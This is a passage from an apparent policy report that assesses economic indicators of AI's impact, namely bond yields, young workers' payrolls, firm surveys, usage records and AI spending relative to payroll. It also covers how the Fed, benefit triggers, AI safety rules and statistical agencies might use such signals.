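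Heavy borrowing to build data centers could have raised real rates directly. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) describes a study of 14 bond issues by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle since 2023. On announcement days, the ten-year Treasury yield rose about 0.038 percentage points more than on other days. If all these increases had lasted, they would have added about half a percentage point in total. The five companies borrowed about $160 billion in dollar-denominated debt in the first three quarters of 2026, equal to a fifth of what the US Treasury raised in bonds of ten years or more.

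This connection to AI differs from the one Chow and colleagues proposed. A company that borrows $10 billion for servers competes with other borrowers for savings, whether or not the servers ever earn anything. A Reuters column argues that the bond market may be adjusting to both heavy investment and higher productivity, and rates alone can't show how much each contributes.

Expected monetary policy may also explain the rise in yields. A long-term yield is roughly the average of the short-term rates investors expect, plus a term premium, the extra return they want for tying up their money. PIMCO's *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield* (2026) attributed most of the rise up to May to expected short-term rates. In early December the two-year yield was 4.86 percent, only 0.21 percentage points below the ten-year yield, so investors evidently expected high short-term rates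 soon. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) cites fear of inflation, changing expectations of the Federal Reserve and AI borrowing as causes of the May surge that took 30-year yields to their highest since 2007.

Monetary policy cannot fully explain long-term interest rates, however. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted in February that the ten-year yield had stayed somewhat above 4 percent for a year and a half while the central bank cut its own rate by 1.75 points. Rates for the distant future had risen. Either an expected AI boom or worries about government debt would have that effect.

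Two falls in AI optimism give conflicting evidence on the question. In mid-October, the ten-year yield fell 0.09 percentage points during what Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, called an AI scare, even though inflation reports had just come in high. In early November, shares in AI companies fell sharply while long-term yields barely moved. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, concluded that government deficits were keeping yields up. Neither event is a clean test, because frightened investors often buy government bonds, which pushes yields down whatever they think of AI.

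Interest rates are available sooner than any other indicator because bonds trade all day and past prices are not revised. They are also the only economic indicator here that could, in theory, react to an expected catastrophe. However, they can give false alarms, and their movements can be hard to attribute to AI. Ten-year inflation-protected bonds yielded about 4 percent in early 2000, at the height of enthusiasm about the internet, and no transformation followed.

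### Payrolls of workers aged 22 to 25

A company that needs fewer people can often stop hiring before it dismisses anyone, so people looking for their first job may be the first to lose out. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this pattern in the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. The records cover millions of workers each month and include their ages, job titles and pay, so researchers can follow groups too narrow for most official surveys, such as software developers aged 22 to 25.

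Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and divided them into five groups. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell 6 percent in the group where AI could do the most, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose 6 to 9 percent. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by almost a fifth from its peak in late 2022.

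A weak company might cut all its young staff for reasons unrelated to AI. To allow for this, the researchers compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. In simplified form:

relative change = (1 + change in exposed jobs) ÷ (1 + change in other jobs) − 1

Suppose a firm has 50 young workers in exposed jobs and 50 in other jobs. If the first group shrinks to 44 and the second grows to 52, exposed employment has fallen about 15 percent relative to the rest, although the firm has only 4 percent fewer young workers in total. In the real data, the relative decline was 13 percent, and a November 2025 revision with newer figures raised it to 16 percent.

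Two other results make AI a more plausible cause. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mainly used AI to do tasks for them, but not where they mainly used it to learn or check their work. The pattern remained when the researchers left out technology companies and computer occupations. Pay changed little, so firms seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer people instead of offering lower wages.

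### Objections to the payroll evidence

Timing is the main difficulty in attributing the fall in employment to AI. Employment began to fall around the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022, before many firms could have reorganized around it. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in March 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. A tax change in 2022 also made American software development more expensive, because companies could no longer deduct the full cost in the year they paid it.

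Comparing jobs within a firm controls for anything that affects all its staff equally, but not for things that affect some jobs more than others. The tax change affected programmers more than receptionists, and firms that expect hard times may stop hiring junior analysts first. The results outside computer jobs weaken these explanations but don't rule them out, because rising interest rates can hurt junior office jobs in many industries.

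The within-firm comparison can also miss an effect of AI. Suppose a new company uses AI to do bookkeeping with almost no staff and takes half the customers of a traditional firm, which then cuts every kind of job by half. Employment at the traditional firm falls equally in exposed and unexposed jobs, so the comparison shows no effect. The main sample also leaves out new companies, because it includes only firms that used ADP throughout the period.

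This matters because, in the model from *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), employment falls gradually when AI replaces workers inside existing firms, but can fall suddenly when firms made up mostly of AI outcompete firms made up of people. The payroll comparison is much better suited to the gradual case, in which a government needs a warning less urgently.

### Studies that find little effect

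Other researchers have found almost no effect from AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than about 2 percent on pay or hours. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale University used the American household survey to report that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it had in the early years of the internet, but that the change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

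These findings are compatible with a large effect on a small group. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 8 percent of all jobs and a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations. If employment in that group fell 16 percent and nobody found other work, total employment would fall by only about a quarter of 1 percent, which would be hard to see in a national average. The Danish study covers workers of all ages, and Danish firms may also have responded differently from American ones.

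Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve reviewed the evidence in mid-2026 and came to a similar view. AI's effects on the labor market as a whole looked small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. They expect most of the change to come later.

Payroll records reach researchers within weeks, but researchers took much longer to recognize the pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* appeared 33 months after ChatGPT, and economists were still arguing about the cause a year later. An agency that already ran the comparison every month could save much of that time, but it would still need enough months of data to separate the effect of AI from a hiring slump. The comparison would also show only lost work, not faster growth or dangerous systems.

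### Surveys of firms

Firms have to use AI before it can change production, so a rise in use should come before a rise in productivity. The US Census Bureau has asked about AI since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million firms, and it publishes results every two weeks. The share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from less than 4 percent at the start to about 10 percent two years later. The Bureau also asks firms what they expect to do in the next six months, which could add some lead time.

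In late 2025 the bureau began asking whether firms used AI in any business function, instead of only in producing goods or services. The share of firms reporting AI use jumped to roughly 17 percent. Some firms had been using AI for marketing or accounting and had correctly answered no to the old question. If the two series were joined, AI use would appear to rise by more than half in a few weeks.

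The share of firms using AI also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. In an economy with 90 firms of 5 employees and 10 firms of 500, the adoption rate is 10 percent if only the large firms use AI, although they employ 92 percent of workers. If only the small firms use it, the rate is 90 percent, but those firms employ only 8 percent of workers. Weighting firms by employment corrects this but doesn't show how heavily each firm uses AI. According to Carollo and colleagues, most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

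Asking firms whether they use AI becomes less useful as adoption spreads, because the share answering yes cannot exceed 100 percent. Almost every office uses email, for example, but we can't tell from that how much of an office's work depends on it. The most important changes in AI use may come after nearly every firm has answered yes.

Asking managers how much AI has helped gets closer to what a government wants to know, but they may report larger gains than the measured results show. Baslandze and colleagues found this gap among about 750 American executives and suggest that revenue takes time to catch up. A lawyer who drafts a contract in three hours instead of four has noticed a real improvement, but the firm's output per hour rises only if the lawyer spends the spare hour on another client or goes home early.

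Executives' expectations could still be an early signal if they proved accurate. Early in 2026, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues reported on a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 percent of firms said AI had not affected their employment or productivity in the past three years. For the next three, executives predicted modest effects on average, with AI raising productivity by 1.4 percent (about half a point of growth a year) and lowering employment by 0.7 percent. A steep rise in these forecasts from one survey to the next would be worth investigating, though enthusiasm for AI could cause it as easily as experience with it.

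### Records of what people use AI for

AI companies can observe use directly instead of relying on people's memory. For its Economic Index, Anthropic uses software to sort samples of conversations by type of work, without showing staff what individual users wrote. The index also separates conversations in which people hand over a whole task from those in which they work on it with the AI. Between late 2024 and August 2025, the share in which users gave an instruction and let the model complete the task rose from 27 to 39 percent. Among businesses that built Claude into their software, 77 percent of use followed a pattern of automation.

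A shift like this could come well before job losses, and a survey that only records whether a firm uses AI would miss it. But people can delegate tasks to AI without any worker being replaced. Someone who has AI format a spreadsheet may spend the time saved on work that used to go undone. The share of delegated tasks can also rise because the mix of users changes, such as when many programmers join a service, even if nobody has changed how they work.

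Total use can mislead in a similar way. In September 2025, OpenAI and outside economists published a study of ChatGPT conversations on consumer plans. By July of that year, users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, and the share unrelated to work had risen from 53 to 73 percent in twelve months. Anyone who used the growth in messages to measure the growth in AI use at work would have greatly overestimated it.

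Each company also sees only its own customers. If a bank moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI's records show a fall in use and Anthropic's show a rise, although the bank is doing the same work. Firms that run freely available models on their own computers don't appear in any AI company's records. Carollo and colleagues cite payments data from the company Ramp in which less than 6 percent of businesses used platforms associated with such models. But on services that let developers switch between models, the freely available ones' share of use had recently risen a lot. Technically advanced customers use those services, and other firms may later make the same choices.

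Usage records could be available the next day and are obviously connected to AI. But the companies decide what to count and when to publish it, so they could change their categories, stop publishing, or emphasize whichever figures suit them. This would be less of a problem if a statistical agency collected the records regularly.

### AI spending compared with payroll

The model in *Organizing Intelligence* helps to explain why success on tests of AI may not lead to economic change. Imas, Koh and Legg, who work at Google DeepMind, imagine coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the opposite scores. A firm that needs both skills combines them as the clinic combined diagnosis and treatment:

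competence = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ average coding skill + 1 ÷ average writing skill)

A coder or a writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 at both would easily beat any of these people individually but could still lose to the team. Capability indexes, which score models one at a time, may therefore rise long before firms find it worthwhile to replace people.

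The model also accounts for how well workers coordinate. In human firms, misunderstandings and conflicting aims eventually outweigh the benefits of adding people, which limits how large a firm can grow. Copies of an AI might coordinate so well that each addition makes the others more productive. Imas and colleagues find that crossing this threshold could produce a sudden shift toward very large firms made up mostly of AI. They present this as a scenario that follows from their assumptions, not as a forecast, and note that today's AI systems coordinate poorly.

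What firms choose to pay for reflects both skill and coordination. In the model, a firm can run as many copies of an AI as it likes for the price of the computing, while skilled people are scarce and command higher wages. A simple way to follow the choice between them is to compare the two bills:

AI intensity = spending on AI ÷ payroll

A firm with a payroll of $10 million that spends $100,000 on AI has an intensity of 1 percent. Unlike the share of firms using AI, this ratio depends on how heavily firms use AI, and it can rise far above 100 percent.

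A rough calculation suggests that the national ratio of AI spending to payroll is still low. Korinek and McKelvey estimated American AI services revenue at $164 billion in 2025, about 1 percent of what American employees earned. Households and foreign customers paid some of it, so the ratio for American firms was lower. If AI spending grew as fast as spending on computing did in 2025, about 2.4-fold a year, and payroll stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 1 percent to about 6 percent after two years and 33 percent after four. At that rate, a government that saw the ratio pass 6 percent would have about two years before it reached a third.

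The ratio's main weakness is that falling AI prices could keep it small even as AI took over a great deal of work. Suppose the firm above replaces employees who earned $2 million with AI that costs an extra $50,000. Its payroll falls by a fifth, but its AI intensity rises only from 1 to 1.9 percent. The ratio can also rise in a recession, when firms dismiss people and keep their software. Tracking payroll relative to sales as well would reduce both problems.

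An average would also hide the sudden change the model describes. Suppose an industry has 99 firms like the one above, and another company enters with a payroll of $1 million and an AI bill of $5 million. The newcomer's intensity is 500 percent, but the industry's rises only to 1.5 percent. A better warning would be the share of an industry's sales going to companies that spend more on AI than on people. If that share grew quickly, AI-heavy firms would be taking customers from firms that depend on people, which the payroll comparison within firms could not detect.

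Tax agencies already have payroll data for most firms, but no agency regularly collects data on what firms spend on AI. Firms might struggle to report this spending accurately in a survey because AI often comes bundled with other software. Bills from the main AI providers would show much of it, but not what companies spend running AI on their own machines.

The table judges each indicator by the four tests.

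| Indicator | Does it move early? | False alarms | Can people trace it to AI? | Delay before people can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest rates | Possibly years ahead, if investors foresee the change, but the direction is disputed | Frequent, from deficits, monetary policy and investment booms | Poorly | None for the data; the cause may stay unclear |
| Payrolls of young workers | Before wider job losses, if firms cut hiring first | Likely in hiring slumps | Fairly well within firms; poorly when whole firms lose business | Weeks for the data, but years to agree on the first results |
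| Share of firms using AI | Before productivity gains | Common, since light use counts fully and questions change | Yes, but not to any economic effect | Weeks |
| Executives' estimates | Perceived gains come before measured ones | Likely when enthusiasm is high | Only by the executives' own judgment | Weeks to months |
| AI companies' usage records | Before changes in jobs or output | Common, from personal use and changing customers | Yes, but not to any economic effect | Potentially a day; in practice, whenever companies publish |
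| AI spending relative to payroll | Probably before large job losses, unless AI is very cheap | Some, from recessions and wasteful spending | Yes for the spending, less clearly for the payroll | Unknown, because no agency collects it yet |

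## What policy needs from a warning

No indicator passes all four tests, but a government can reasonably act before it is certain. How sure it needs to be depends on what each kind of mistake would cost:

act if: chance that the change is real > cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

If acting needlessly and failing to act would do equal harm, a government should act once it thinks the change is more likely than not. If failing to act would do nine times as much harm as acting needlessly, a 10 percent chance is enough.

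| Decision | When to act | Cost of acting needlessly | Cost of failing to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | A year or so before the change affects prices and jobs | Inflation or unemployment, until a later meeting corrects the rate | Much the same |
| Benefits and taxes | Before large job losses, with laws and payment systems ready | Unneeded payments, which can stop | Households without income, and less revenue from taxes on wages |
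| Limits on dangerous AI | Before a developer uses or releases the system | Delayed products, and perhaps a lead lost to rivals | Possibly irreversible harm |

### The Federal Reserve's debate about AI

Before Kevin Warsh became chairman of the Federal Reserve in spring 2026, he argued that an AI boom would justify low interest rates. In an interview quoted by GlobeSt (2026), he called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes". If AI lets firms produce more from the same workers, the economy can grow faster before prices rise. Greenspan made a similar bet in 1996.

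A formula that the economist John Taylor published in 1993 helps to show where Warsh's critics disagree:

policy rate = neutral real rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can produce without pushing up inflation. Inflation is 2 percent throughout the table.

| | Neutral real rate | Output gap | Policy rate |
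|---|---|---|---|
| No boom | 1.0% | 0 | 3.0% |
| Capacity rises 2%, spending stays the same | 1.0% | −2% | 2.0% |
| Capacity rises 2%, spending rises 4% because people expect a long boom | 1.5% | +2% | 4.5% |

The same gain in capacity can justify lower or higher interest rates, depending on whether people expect it. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) reports that Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, made this argument in May. In his view, a surprise boom, as in 1995, leaves room for lower rates, but the Fed should worry more about inflation if everyone already expects the boom, as in 1999.

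Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, thinks interest rates might have to stay higher even if inflation fell, because permanently faster productivity growth would make firms want to invest more and their borrowing would push rates up (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). Barr, another governor, said in February that the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason for cutting rates (Bloomberg 2026, *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate*). Outside the Fed, Kedia warned that treating AI as certain to lower inflation could lead to premature cuts (Kedia 2026, *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform*).

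So far, events have favored the critics. By June, some Fed officials saw clearer evidence that AI investment was raising demand than that it was raising productivity across the economy (Axios 2026, *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*). Data center construction has pushed up demand for chips, electricity and copper, and smartphone prices rose in October at their fastest pace on record. In September the Fed voted unanimously for its first rate increase in three years (Mueller 2026, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*). AI was only part of the reason, since the war with Iran had also raised energy prices.

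In October the Fed kept its rate at 3.75 to 4 percent. Chairman Warsh said productivity growth was strong but inflation was too high (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). Jefferson said in November that AI was adding to inflation now and might reduce it later, but he did not estimate when. Schneider reported that another quarter-point increase was likely on December 9 (*Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, 2026).

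These increases are consistent with Warsh's view of the long run, because demand can rise as soon as companies order servers, but capacity rises only when the servers help people produce more. Productivity statistics are a poor guide to when that will happen, since a pickup of 0.7 points can take more than a decade to confirm.

If the Fed follows Taylor's formula and wrongly believes that capacity has risen 2 percent, it will set the rate 1 point too low. Inflation should then rise, and the Fed can correct the rate at a later meeting, although the inflation may take a year or more to appear and to reverse. Athanasios Orphanides and John Williams have proposed rules that avoid much of this problem by adjusting the rate in response to inflation and changes in unemployment, which requires no estimate of capacity or of the neutral rate.

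Budget mistakes are harder to reverse, because governments commit money for years ahead. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for Congress, added an AI productivity gain to its main forecast for the first time. It estimates that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth would change ten-year federal borrowing by about $300 billion. CSIS calculates that borrowing would be about $2.2 trillion higher than forecast if the part of the recent pickup that came from slower growth in hours proved temporary. That corresponds to about 0.7 percentage points of annual productivity growth, as much as the whole pickup by Syverson's measure.

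### Benefits that start automatically

Governments can be slow to help people who lose work. In 2020 Congress created benefits for the self-employed within weeks of the first lockdowns, but many states took a month or more to start paying because they had no system for people without an employer. A law passed in advance can shorten this delay by starting benefits when an indicator crosses a threshold.

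American unemployment insurance already has such a trigger. In its basic form, the Extended Benefits program adds 13 weeks of payments in a state when at least 5 percent of insured workers are drawing benefits and that rate is at least 20 percent above its average for the same season in the previous two years.

This trigger suits recessions better than lasting job losses. If the rate rose from 2 to 6 percent and stayed there, the extra payments would stop in the third year, because 6 percent would no longer be unusual. The trigger would also miss many young people looking for their first job, since they have no earnings record to qualify them for benefits. In October, Warsh noted that new claims were at their lowest level in generations. This is compatible with the fall in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records.

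In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending money to households whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the past year. The rate crossed that threshold in mid-2024, partly because more people were looking for work, but no recession followed. At the size Sahm proposed, 0.7 percent of GDP, the unneeded payments would have cost about $200 billion.

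OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, proposed that larger unemployment benefits, wage insurance and cash payments begin when measures of AI job losses pass set levels. They would end once conditions improve.

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays help when the job losses are real. Suppose a government tracks how far the gap in unemployment rates between AI-exposed and other occupations is above or below its usual size. Benefits begin the first time this figure passes the threshold. In normal times the figure averages zero, with random quarterly noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Once AI starts displacing workers, it rises by an average of 0.25 points a quarter.

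To compare the costs, suppose that such a wave of job losses has a 5 percent chance of beginning each year, and that each month of delay does $4 billion of harm. The last two columns add the average annual costs of delay and false alarms.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Average delay | Annual cost if a false alarm costs $20 billion | Annual cost if a false alarm costs $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
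| 0.75 points | 4 years | 8 months | $7.0 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 1.00 point | 11 years | 11 months | $4.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 1.25 points | 40 years | 14 months | $3.2 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 1.50 points | 185 years | 17 months | $3.4 billion | $3.3 billion |

If false alarms are expensive, the best of these thresholds is 1.25 points. If payments stop quickly after a mistake, so that a false alarm costs only $4 billion, the best is 1 point, and help arrives about three months sooner. Waiting for two quarters in a row above 0.75 points gives a similar result to the 1.25-point threshold, with a false alarm about every 60 years and an average delay of 14 months. These delays don't include the publication delay.

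A policy can also be triggered by mistake if it relies on an early estimate that is later revised. Suppose a tax on capital took effect whenever the labor share fell below 54 percent. The first estimate for late 2025, 53.8 percent, would have triggered the tax, and the later revision to 54.4 percent would have cancelled it. Counts of benefit claims are safer triggers because they change less after publication.

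Taxes need attention in advance because revenue from taxes on wages could shrink just as more people needed support. If 5 percent of a $31 trillion economy moved from wages taxed at 25 percent to capital income taxed at 15 percent, the government would lose about $155 billion a year. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a set share of world output. A threshold of 1 percent of world output, which is more than $1 trillion, would be too high to give early warning, but a company would have made the promise before it became rich enough to resist one.

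### Why AI safety rules use other evidence

Rules on dangerous AI mostly rely on tests of the systems and on information from their developers. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require federal testing of the most advanced systems before release. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally to the state. Such models might have no customers and therefore hardly affect GDP.

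Economic data would usually come too late for these decisions. They also don't show which system is dangerous or which company should stop using it. A test applies to a particular model, so if it shows that the model can help someone build a weapon, a regulator can require better safeguards before release.

The costs of the two mistakes also differ greatly. Suppose that delaying a model needlessly would cost $20 billion, and that releasing it could cause $2 trillion of harm that a delay would prevent. By the formula above, the regulator should delay the release if the chance of harm is more than about 1 percent. The regulator could not use productivity figures to tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance, and this may be hard to do with tests too. A regulator that assumed large enough harm could also justify delaying almost any model. Delay does less good if a rival soon releases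 something similar.

Some rules use training compute as a first filter. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify regulators within two weeks of learning that it will pass that level. This gives regulators early notice, sometimes before training ends, but a fixed threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given quality falls by nearly two-thirds a year, matching a model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train today will take only about 0.4 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below the threshold.

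Company disclosure has its own weakness, since developers know more than regulators and have reasons to play down risks. Anthropic, for example, gave different accounts in public and in private of how fast its research was accelerating. Economic data play a small part in deciding who must disclose. SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### Plans for better official data

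Better data would help most with decisions about lost work. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag's June 2026 report for the Economic Innovation Group, makes eleven recommendations that mostly build on existing American surveys and records. Brookings' *Counting AI*, by Christos Makridis and Brynjolfsson, proposes first creating an index of AI use based on data from AI providers, then reforming the national accounts.

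| Plan | What it would add | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Innovation Group report | More AI questions in federal surveys, and links between AI use and employment records | Advice; agencies could do some of it themselves, but some needs new rules on sharing data |
| *Counting AI* | A frequent index of AI use by industry and region | Advice; nothing in it obliges AI companies to take part |
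| AI Workforce Research Hub | Regular federal analysis of AI's effects on jobs and wages | Part of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which is not a law; two bills also provide for it |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly company reports on layoffs and hiring due to AI | Senate bill introduced in November 2025 |
| AI DATA Act | Wider federal data collection and an annual report on AI and the workforce | Bipartisan Senate bill |

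The bills create no duties unless Congress passes them, and any not passed by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. A bipartisan group of senators has also sent a letter asking the statistical agencies to collect figures on hires, job postings and layoffs related to AI, but the letter does not require them to do so.

Layoffs due to AI are hard to count. New York added a question about automation to its mass-layoff notices in March 2025, and in the first months no employer answered yes. Companies may want to avoid bad publicity, or may not know whether automation caused the layoffs. Goldschlag expects such answers to become less reliable as firms use AI for longer and change other things around it. Layoff reports also miss jobs that firms never fill, unless the reports cover hiring.

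The Brookings index would measure AI use by counting the tokens that models process and converting them into a common unit. Makridis and Brynjolfsson suggest that a surge in one industry's use could signal changes in its jobs. But if answers keep getting longer as fast as Korinek and McKelvey found, the index could more than double in a year even if people asked no more questions.

*Counting AI* also treats high use alongside rising productivity as a sign that AI is working, and high use alongside weak productivity as a sign that GDP may be missing the benefits. An index read that way could never show that AI was failing to help. The index would be much more informative if agencies could match the data with each firm's output and employment.

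### What agencies can afford to ask

Low response rates limit how much policymakers can learn from new survey questions. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey contacts about 200,000 firms in each two-week round, and only 10 to 15 percent respond. That still gives at least 20,000 answers, so random error in the national figure is small. Bias is the greater danger, because firms that use AI may be more or less likely to reply than other firms.

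Suppose 18 percent of firms use AI. If 15 percent of them respond to a survey, compared with 10 percent of other firms, the survey will show that about 25 percent use it. Statisticians can correct for differences in size and industry, but not for an interest in AI that they cannot observe. Smaller groups also provide too few answers. The bureau withholds about 28 percent of its state-level figures to protect confidentiality.

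Goldschlag also recommends adding AI questions to the monthly survey of job openings, but only about a third of employers respond to it, and a longer questionnaire could lower that share. Firms are legally required to answer the larger Annual Business Survey, but its results describe conditions about two years earlier. Another annual survey was due to include a question about AI spending for 2025. The answers would provide the spending figures missing from the comparison with payrolls, but in mid-2026 that survey's latest published data were for 2023.

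Existing records could provide information sooner without asking firms anything new. Employers must report each new hire within 20 days, and states send the reports to a national directory at least twice a month. Goldschlag proposes linking this directory to Census Bureau employment data, which now appear about nine months late. If the agencies added workers' occupations from tax forms, they could track the hiring of young programmers nationwide instead of relying on one payroll company's data. The agencies would need legal permission to share the records and staff to match them.

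Federal statistical agencies are already short of staff and money. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting consumer prices in three metropolitan areas for lack of resources, and CSIS describes the federal statistical system as deteriorating. Without extra funding, an agency that takes on AI measurement may have to cut something else. The bureau's whole budget, about $700 million a year, is small compared with the decisions that depend on its data. An error of 0.1 percentage points in forecast productivity growth changes federal borrowing by an average of $30 billion a year.
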